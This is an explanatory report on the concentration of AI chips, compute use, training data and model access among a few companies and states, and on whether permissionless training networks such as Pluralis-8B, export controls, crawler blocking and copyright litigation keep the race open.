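# Concentration of AI compute, data and access, and whether the race can be kept open to many participants

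## What the race is and what it would mean to keep it open

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies compete in it, and states finance, supply or restrain them. An entrant needs specialised chips, large amounts of data and, increasingly, the use of existing AI models. Among people who want the race to stay open to many participants, some want to build on a finished model, some want to help make one, and some only want to be sure that a seller will keep serving them.

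### What a model is and what it consumes

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. The program reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts each next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. After billions of predictions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

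All this takes compute. Vipra and Myers West (2023) point out in *Computational Power and AI* that "compute" can mean a number of calculations, the chips, or the hardware and software together. The most important sense for the race is the capacity a developer needs to train, test and run models. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

The final training run, which produces the weights of a named model, is the best-known use of compute but one of the smaller ones. Developers experiment first, trying out ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data, and training models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6 per cent going to the final runs of released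 models. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably had a somewhat larger share of the actual calculation because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Serving users also takes compute, because the model must run through its weights for every token of every answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs everything on one pool of chips and has more demand than it can meet, so customers and researchers compete for the same machines. A newcomer must pay for the experiments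 that precede a training run and for serving users afterward, as well as for the run itself.

### Why scale favours the rich

Developers build larger models because size has paid. A model with more weights, trained on more text, predicts better, and this has held over many orders of magnitude, although each further gain of the same size multiplies the bill. A rule of thumb gives the compute for one training run:

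training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations each weight takes part in for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen while the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen while the training program works out the correction. If a model uses only some of its weights on any one token, only those weights count.

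Pluralis-8B, which the company Pluralis Research trained in May and June 2026, provides a check on the rule. It has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, so the rule gives 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. Some excess is unsurprising because the rule leaves out the step in which a model compares tokens with one another, and the machines in this run repeated part of their work to save memory.

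The compute for Pluralis-8B would cost roughly $37,000 to $173,000 in a data centre, which a university department could afford. This estimate uses Denain and Wu's assumptions that a chip with a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second reaches 15 to 35 per cent of that speed in practice and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A model with a hundred times the parameters, trained on a hundred times the text, would need ten thousand times the compute. On the same assumptions, its final training run alone would cost $370 million to $1.7 billion.

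Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Conventional training on that scale needs very fast links between the chips, so an entrant must build or rent a cluster that has them. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that, as a result, AI is gathering in ever larger data centres, unlike the computers that shrank and spread from the 1970s on, and that the few who can afford these centres may capture all the economic value.

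### Three things people call "open"

An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download and run, even if the licence restricts how they use it. Meta's Llama models are the usual example. Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, complains that this openness is thin because outsiders cannot see the training data, copy the training code or help make the next Llama. Having the weights does make them independent of any seller, since Meta cannot take back the copies they already hold, even if it stops releasing models.

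The reverse was true of Pluralis-8B. Contributors joined the training over the internet, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and joining did not depend on a service that sold the model's answers. The model was split into seven consecutive stages, and each contributor's machine held only one, so someone could help train it for weeks without getting a usable copy.

Long, who founded Pluralis Research, wants people to be able to join in training a model without being able to download it, and the reasoning explains why it is hard to offer both. Long argues that volunteers will never supply enough compute for a leading model, so contributors must earn something. They can earn only if the network can charge for the model's use, and it cannot charge for long if any contributor can copy the weights and serve them more cheaply. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues,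 2026) therefore proposes transforming the pieces of the model every 30 seconds or so, which makes pieces from different moments incompatible and prevents anyone from collecting a usable full set over time. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis kept machines of its own in every stage, so the operator, unlike the contributors, had the whole model on its machines.

The third meaning is hosted access, the right to buy the use of a model, such as Claude, that stays on its owner's servers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that many Claude customers pay by the token. They cannot download Claude's weights or join in its training, and Anthropic can change the terms or end the service.

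Avraham and colleagues call their run, Pluralis-8B, permissionless. Strictly, a permissionless system is open to anyone who meets its technical rules, without anyone's approval, whereas a whitelisted system admits only participants approved in advance. Pluralis-8B fits the strict sense badly. Its published requirements were technical (an accepted graphics card, 80 gigabytes of memory, and a fast, responsive connection). But a central program, the Authorizer, decided which machines entered and when, and the operator could shut a machine out by declining to renew its credential. The run took about 60 outside machines at a time, and only 208 of the 612 clients that asked to join ever got in. Most rejected requests failed because the run was full. That is milder than refusing a machine on its merits, but the operator had set the limit.

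### Owning, using and switching off

One company can own a chip that another uses, and either may be able to stop the work. OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and rented what it used, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Anthropic rents on a very large scale, and its contracts differ in who can end them. Its agreement with SpaceXAI covers up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia capacity, and Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Under a contract with Google, Anthropic must pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips, and it can leave only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, a reseller of Claude and a competitor.

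The same distinction applies to models. Anthropic can cut off a Claude customer, but Meta cannot do the same to someone who has downloaded Llama. If that person runs Llama on rented chips, the company renting them out can still cut off access to the chips.

Economists measure how concentrated a resource is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), or concentration index. It is the sum of the squared shares of all holders. For three holders with 50, 30 and 20 per cent:

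0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

The index approaches 0 when many small holders divide the resource and equals 1 when a single holder has everything. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same value, in this case about 2.6. (Competition authorities often work in percentages instead, and would write 3,800.)

The concentration index depends heavily on whether it is calculated from shares of ownership or shares of use. Suppose the largest of the three owners, with 50 per cent of the chips, rents four fifths of them to a fourth company that owns none. The shares of use become 10, 30, 20 and 40 per cent, and the index for use drops to 0.30, while the index for ownership stays at 0.38. If the owner can cancel the rental at short notice, the lower figure understates how concentrated the market is.

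### The argument in four claims

The case for worrying about concentration, and for answering it with open networks, joins four claims that can stand or fall separately:

1. A small number of companies and states hold the chips, the data and the access to capable models.
2. Holding them gives power over others.
3. Recursive usefulness makes the advantage grow: having capable AI helps its holder to build more capable AI.
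4. Permissionless networks can reverse this.

In 2023, Vipra and Myers West described compute as monopolised at key points of the supply chain. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, extends the claim to models and talent, and adds that universities are largely shut out of systems that grew from their own research. But Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half.

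*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) gives the most usable test for power over others. Marciniak argues that concentration, though not wrongful in itself, turns into a kind of private government, and that this is most dangerous when people need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it decides and have nowhere to appeal. Konwinski gives the example of Anthropic, which adopted a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems, then reversed it after criticism. The main doubt is whether such power will last. Epoch AI, looking back on 2025, judged that frontier capabilities (the highest level existing at the time) were likely to become widely available within a year, and that a company would struggle to hold a market advantage without continual improvement.

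Long answers that doubt with the example of Standard Oil, which built its monopoly by controlling distribution. Over the same period, the price of kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5 and its quality became uniform. The comparison shows that a cheap, standard product can coexist with a monopoly. It is weaker on whether new competitors can enter the market, because anybody can copy released weights for free, unlike a refinery.

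Marciniak describes a loop, also found among car makers and airlines, in which compute yields better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue buys more compute. Recursive usefulness is the stronger claim that the models themselves do part of the research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes this possibility seriously enough to call for institutions, built in advance, to guard against an extreme concentration of power that would be hard to undo. Denain and Wu give a reason for doubt. If most research compute goes into finding out what works, a follower who learns the leader's results can skip much of the expense. A follower should then spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The newsletter Forward Future suggests that AI may find ways to make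 AI cheaper faster than its need for compute grows, in which case capability would spread out again.

Optimism about permissionless networks comes largely from people building them. Long expects these networks to eventually train models beyond the frontier. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) claims more cautiously that networks of smaller actors can train capable models if training can be divided into pieces small enough for consumer hardware. Pluralis-8B is evidence that training can be divided this way for a model with 8.6 billion parameters.

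Doubters point to scale and membership rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists the shortage of compute and free-riding among the obstacles to any shared AI resource. It draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that long-lived commons such as fisheries and irrigation systems tend to have clear boundaries and known members. A network that anyone may join lacks that protection and needs another way to get people to contribute honestly. Konwinski puts more hope in a research commons funded by public and philanthropic money, but concedes that even a well-funded one would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories.

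## Who owns and uses AI chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute. These five American companies are the largest owners of data centres and are commonly known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71 per cent of the compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of Google's share comes from tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs itself, while the other four have relied mainly on Nvidia chips.

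Epoch AI counts chips of different makes in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million. Google held about 5 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. The measure leaves out memory and software, so two fleets with the same count can do different amounts of work.

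These shares put the concentration index for owners at 0.115 or more. Google's 25 per cent contributes 0.0625, and the other four owners contribute at least 0.053, which is what they would contribute if they split their 46 per cent equally. About nine owners with equal shares would produce an index close to that minimum.

### How the ownership estimates work

No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It first estimates how many chips each maker has delivered, using reported revenue, typical prices and whatever the companies disclose. It then assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and Huawei's to a single category for China.

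Nvidia's chips are harder to trace to their owners because Nvidia has many customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half using analysts' figures, such as Bloomberg's, which put Microsoft at 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta at 9.3 per cent. Finally, it checks the results against each company's capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales had stayed at 11 per cent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment in a year of heavy spending on AI. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised its estimate to about 13 per cent.

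The result is the median of many simulated runs, and the uncertainty is considerable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90 per cent range is about twice the bottom for most individual chip types. The totals include delivered chips not yet switched on and do not subtract retired ones. They count rented chips under the owner rather than the renter.

In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the world total by around 5 per cent (*Changelog*, 2026). The double counting probably explains why Epoch AI first put the hyperscalers' share at about two thirds, up from about 60 per cent. The correction raised both figures, so the upward trend remained.

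Sales in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether hyperscale companies' share of AI chips is falling. In the quarter to 25 October, hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Sales to them grew by 71 per cent in a year, while sales to everyone else grew by 195 per cent. These rates imply that the hyperscale share fell from about 69 to 56 per cent, though Nvidia's category seems to be wider than Epoch AI's five companies. However, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of compute in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Some of that may not stay with Google, since Anthropic planned to buy its own TPUs in 2026.

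### Who uses the chips

Most of the companies that train the leading models rent their chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using at the end of 2025. The figures cover research, training and serving users.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
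| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Their share of the world total depends on how many of the 20 million chips sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two, which would put the five's share at 38 or 51 per cent. But slower installation would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, so Epoch AI's judgement in May that the five used less than half still looks right. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts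 and advertisements, run open-weight models, or serve smaller developers and the many uses of AI outside language.

The evidence is stronger for some developers than for others. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the power draw of Nvidia's servers. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. Anthropic's figure rests on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap.

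Google DeepMind's figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which an estimated 69 per cent were running, or 3.42 million.
2. Google has said that about half its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other.
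3. DeepMind's share is therefore 46 per cent, which gives 1.58 million.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI were therefore using about the same amount of computing capacity. But Google can decide internally to move chips from advertising to DeepMind, and can also reassign its cloud capacity as customers' contracts expire, while OpenAI has to find another company to rent from. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, although they compete with its own AI laboratory.

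### If the laboratories keep growing faster

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. A developer that kept up this lead would see its share of the world's compute grow by a third each year:

share after t years = starting share × (4/3)ᵗ

A share that grows by a third each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute. Their share would pass 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. About six months later they would need more than all the compute in the world, so either their compute or the world's has to start growing at a different rate before then.

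OpenAI's compute and the world's have probably both begun to grow more slowly. OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 implies that its power capacity will grow about 2.5 times a year, down from three. If chips keep improving as they did when a tripling of power meant a quadrupling of compute, OpenAI's compute will grow about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI finds that the compute added worldwide each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year, and if that continues, growth in the total stock will approach the same rate. The ratio of 3.3 to 2.5 is still about four to three, so OpenAI's share would still double in about 2.4 years. But this estimate is sensitive to the growth rates. If OpenAI slowed to 3.3 while the world kept tripling, its share would take more than six years to double.

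A lack of money may stop the process sooner. A laboratory with a small share of chips can grow quickly by outbidding other users for those that already exist or are on order. Once the leading laboratories use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as the supply does. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five hyperscalers were on course in June to be investing more than their operations brought in by the third quarter, which would leave them dependent on reserves, lenders and investors. Two doublings from $1 trillion would bring spending to $4 trillion a year, and Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds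 up the economy.

Even if spending stopped growing, a constant budget would add new and better chips each year, so the race would not freeze. But the years before spending levels off may be the hard ones for newcomers. Epoch AI thinks aggressive buying by OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause of the roughly 30 per cent rise in chip rental prices in the first months of 2026.

### The suppliers behind the owners

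The hyperscalers depend on an even smaller group of companies. Nvidia designs the chips that provide about two thirds of the world's AI compute. In its quarter to October 2026, it kept 74.8 per cent of its revenue after direct production costs, a margin few manufacturers with close competitors could sustain.

Other companies make Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three components through the supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces the logic, the part of the chip that calculates. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that supplies data to the logic fast enough to keep it running. The third component is advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins the logic and memory. Earlier in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet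 lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. That share alone gives a concentration index of 0.81, compared with 0.115 or a little more for the ownership of finished chips. A company that designs its own chip to avoid relying on Nvidia, as Google and Amazon did, will usually still need TSMC to make it.

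Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, but memory became the main limit as TSMC expanded its packaging capacity. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of packaging and memory for these chips, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic, most of which went into phones, computers and other equipment. A company entering with a new chip can outbid phone makers for logic, but if it is short of memory it has to wait for new factories or for one of the four to give up its place in the queue. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Logic is also becoming scarcer. Focus Taiwan reported in September 2026 that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines, which make AI chips, were fully booked.

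The largest buyers respond by reserving supply years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months of 2026, and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. Such deals add capacity that might otherwise never be built, but they give the buyers who fund it priority access to the output.

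### China and the export controls

States can cut a competitor off from the supply chain. In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of advanced chips above certain performance thresholds, and a year later it widened the rules. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. The United States restricted the H20 too in April 2025 but relented in July, after which China put its own limits on H20 imports. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings* reports that Nvidia still shipped $2.4 billion of its older Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, but that it assumed no such sales in its forecast for the next quarter.

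At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments, press investigations and the size of the grey market to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because undetected smuggling is hard to estimate. Adding the median raises China's share to roughly 9 per cent. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, estimates that China received about 10 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, and the United States 72 per cent. Neither figure for China includes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which American rules generally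 permit.

Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with about a seventh of the computing power per chip on average. The export controls contribute to both shortfalls. They keep the best lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and they cut off foreign high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei can use only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

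The case for keeping the controls rests on these numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The same numbers are also evidence that the controls reduce openness, because the policy works by keeping capable developers short of chips they would otherwise buy. The controls have also reduced competition for Huawei, which became the largest source of new AI compute in China in 2025, while official Nvidia exports were on hold. Chinese developers are limited by revenue as well as by chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they would have less to spend even in an open market.

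### Does AI tend towards a few suppliers?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more could. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly because developing a model costs a lot upfront, serving each additional customer costs comparatively little, and one general model can serve many industries.

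Suppose development costs $5 billion a year and each customer costs $50 to serve. A company with 100 million customers has an average cost of $100 per customer. If two companies split those customers equally, each still spends $5 billion on development, and the average rises to $150. A larger company can therefore undercut a smaller one and spend the savings on its next model. Reserving memory and data centres in advance strengthens its position, because a competitor may then be unable to get enough of them even if it has the money.

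The example depends on serving customers being cheap, and for AI it is only fairly cheap. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users in 2025, and the compute needed to serve them grows with use. Ordinary software, once written, can be copied almost for free. A single AI supplier would also need enough chips for the whole market, and customers have a reason to go elsewhere when a leader runs short.

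No single company appears to be winning the market yet, either. Among the five developers in the table, the concentration index for compute in use is 0.22, which is between the values for four and five equal competitors. Their relative positions also change, with Anthropic's compute rising from about 54 per cent of OpenAI's at the end of 2024 to 68 per cent a year later. Vipra and Korinek themselves expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, which fits the finding in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

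Price trends partly support optimism about access to AI chips. The computing power that a dollar buys has historically grown by about 30 per cent a year, and the rent for an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. But rents rose in 2026, which shows that better chips do not guarantee cheaper access when demand exceeds what factories can produce.

The large amount of compute outside the leading laboratories is a stronger reason to think the race can stay open, as long as newcomers can rent it. Cloud companies other than the hyperscalers are growing fast, which should give small developers more suppliers to choose from. But much of these companies' capacity can go to a few large customers. CoreWeave, one of the largest, got 65 per cent of its revenue in early 2026 from two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI.

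## Training data: public text and the records only operators hold

Any number of developers can train on the same text, but a chip can do only one developer's work at a time. Nobody can own a quarter of the world's text the way Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute. Data can still become concentrated if only some developers have access to it. Access to public text depends on website owners, prices and courts, while access to the records people leave when they use an AI product depends mostly on who runs the product.

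### How the web began to close

Developers have taken most of their training text from the web. They collect it with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save copies, or download it from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has crawled the web since 2008. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) note in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that text derived from Common Crawl made up more than 80 per cent of the training data of Llama and of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

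A website owner can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly owners started doing this. The team audited 14,000 web domains behind three popular training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the largest sources of text, and 10,000 were a random sample. The team retrieved monthly versions of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as closed if its robots.txt barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler from the whole site.

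In the last year of the audit, the share of all the text that was closed to crawlers rose from about 1 per cent to between 5 and 7 per cent. Among the largest sources it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, led by news sites. Terms of service restricted crawling on sites that supplied 45 per cent of C4, though most crawlers do not follow them.

At first these restrictions most affected OpenAI, the best-known company. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9 per cent of the text barred OpenAI, compared with 9.8 per cent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 per cent for Meta. A little-known entrant with its own crawler could therefore reach more of the web than OpenAI. But sites holding 13.3 per cent of the text also barred Common Crawl, which academics and small developers use because they cannot afford to crawl the web themselves.

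By September 2025, 10.6 per cent of the million most-visited websites barred OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2 per cent of the top thousand, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. About 55 per cent of news outlets rated highly factual barred it, compared with under 4 per cent of those rated low. In FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, the share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 per cent in 2020 to 0.26 per cent in 2025. But the share of text that scored well for educational quality grew from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards, so the blocking has not yet made the collection worse overall.

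Old copies of web text also reduce the disadvantage for latecomers. More than 20 per cent of the text that FineWeb's educational subset gathered before 2024 came from sites that now bar Common Crawl, and anyone can still download it. But latecomers cannot easily get what those sites have published since.

### Blocking by default and charging by the page

Robots.txt is only a request, but Cloudflare can block crawlers that ignore it. More than 20 per cent of web domains use its network, and in July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare's figures to explain why site owners were unhappy. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent back, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000.

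In the same month, Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl, which lets website owners charge AI crawlers for access. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent a page, a billion pages would cost $1 million, whether the buyer was Google or a start-up.

Search companies have had a way around such barriers. Lee and Becker, writing for Cloudflare in *Your site, your rules*, explain that a small site needs to appear in search results, so its owner must admit the search company's crawler even if it also collects training data. They announced that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would treat crawlers with both purposes, including Google's and Microsoft's, as training crawlers. Customers who block training would then block these crawlers too, unless they opted out of the change. Google already offers a separate setting that lets sites refuse to have their content used to train its Gemini models, and 8.9 per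 cent of the top million sites used it in 2025.

The policy could narrow the search companies' advantage, but it also means a new developer needs Cloudflare's approval to reach much of the web, because Cloudflare by default blocks crawlers it hasn't verified.

### Licences and lawsuits as entry costs

Some publishers have sold access to particular developers. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several others allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while explicitly refusing other companies' crawlers. Press Gazette's *Can SME licensing deals be bigger for publishers than AI?* gives figures of roughly $1 million to $5 million a year for some medium-sized publishers, and up to $250 million over five years for News Corp's deal with OpenAI. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that News Corp also sold access to Meta for up to $50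 million a year.

Like the upfront cost of developing a model, a fixed licence fee costs more per customer for a developer with fewer customers. A $50 million licence costs 50 cents per user for a company with 100 million users, and $50 per user for a company with one million. Anthropic spent about $50 million on compute on an average day in the first half of 2026, but even a $1 million licence would have cost 6 to 27 times as much as the compute for Pluralis-8B.

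Payment by use removes much of this disadvantage. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence that bases payments on how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the source (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). This kind of licence suits a chatbot that looks up articles while answering, but once a model has trained on an article, nobody can easily measure how much that article contributed to each answer.

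Licences are moving away from training. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals, sees training rights fading from them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* also places the value for publishers in live use of their content. If this continues, licence fees will burden newcomers who want to run an up-to-date assistant more than those who only want to train a model.

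American courts have not resolved whether a developer needs a licence to train. In 2025 the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training on books was fair use, an exception in copyright law, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) points out that Anthropic could have bought the books, and sometimes did. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and a court approved the deal in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

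The settlement equalled about one month of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026. A start-up that had copied the same books would have faced claims over as many works, and a bill of that size would probably have put it out of business. The settlement covers only conduct up to August 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so it gave Anthropic no licence for future use.

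The first federal appeals ruling on AI training went against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, to train a competing search tool. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, partly because it harmed a growing market for licensing the summaries as training data (National Law Review, *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*).

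That reasoning could favour companies that can afford licences. The more licences large developers buy, the more easily a publisher can show that a licensing market exists and that an unlicensed newcomer has damaged it. But in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about Llama, the judge rejected the authors' claim for lost licensing income, while warning that developers will generally need to pay. The Third Circuit's ruling may not apply to language models, since ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing judgments. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* stresses that the court did not rule on generative AI.

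The largest test is the New York litigation against OpenAI, in which publishers assert rights over 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they were still waiting for a ruling in November 2026. The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI's fair-use defence. A win for OpenAI would also help newcomers, because they could train on lawfully obtained text without paying. If OpenAI lost, the leading developers would still have money and existing licences to fall back on.

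Even a clear win on fair use would leave AI companies facing other claims. Reddit's suit against Anthropic now rests on breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. On 4 December 2026 another appeals court revived a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, which accuse OpenAI of removing authors' names and copyright notices from articles before training on them. The court decided only that the two sites may sue, Infobae's *Un tribunal de apelaciones reactivó la demanda de dos medios contra OpenAI* (2026) reports. The sites allege thousands of violations and want at least $2,500 for each.

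### Conversations, coding sessions and practice tasks

Some valuable training data is never published. When someone uses a chatbot, the operator can record the question, the answer, and whether the person complained or tried again. A coding agent, which edits files and runs programs on its own, produces a longer record of commands, errors and corrections. Contracts and privacy settings may stop the operator from training on these records, but competitors normally cannot see them. Developers who release open-weight models don't get these records either when people run the models on their own machines.

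These records show what people want from a model, and web text is a poor substitute for them. Longpre and colleagues compared C4's largest sources with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. News sites supplied nearly 40 per cent of the text, but fewer than 1 per cent of the requests seemed to concern news. More than 30 per cent of requests were for creative writing, which was rare in the web text. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and came through a website popular with programmers, so the proportions may differ for ordinary users today.

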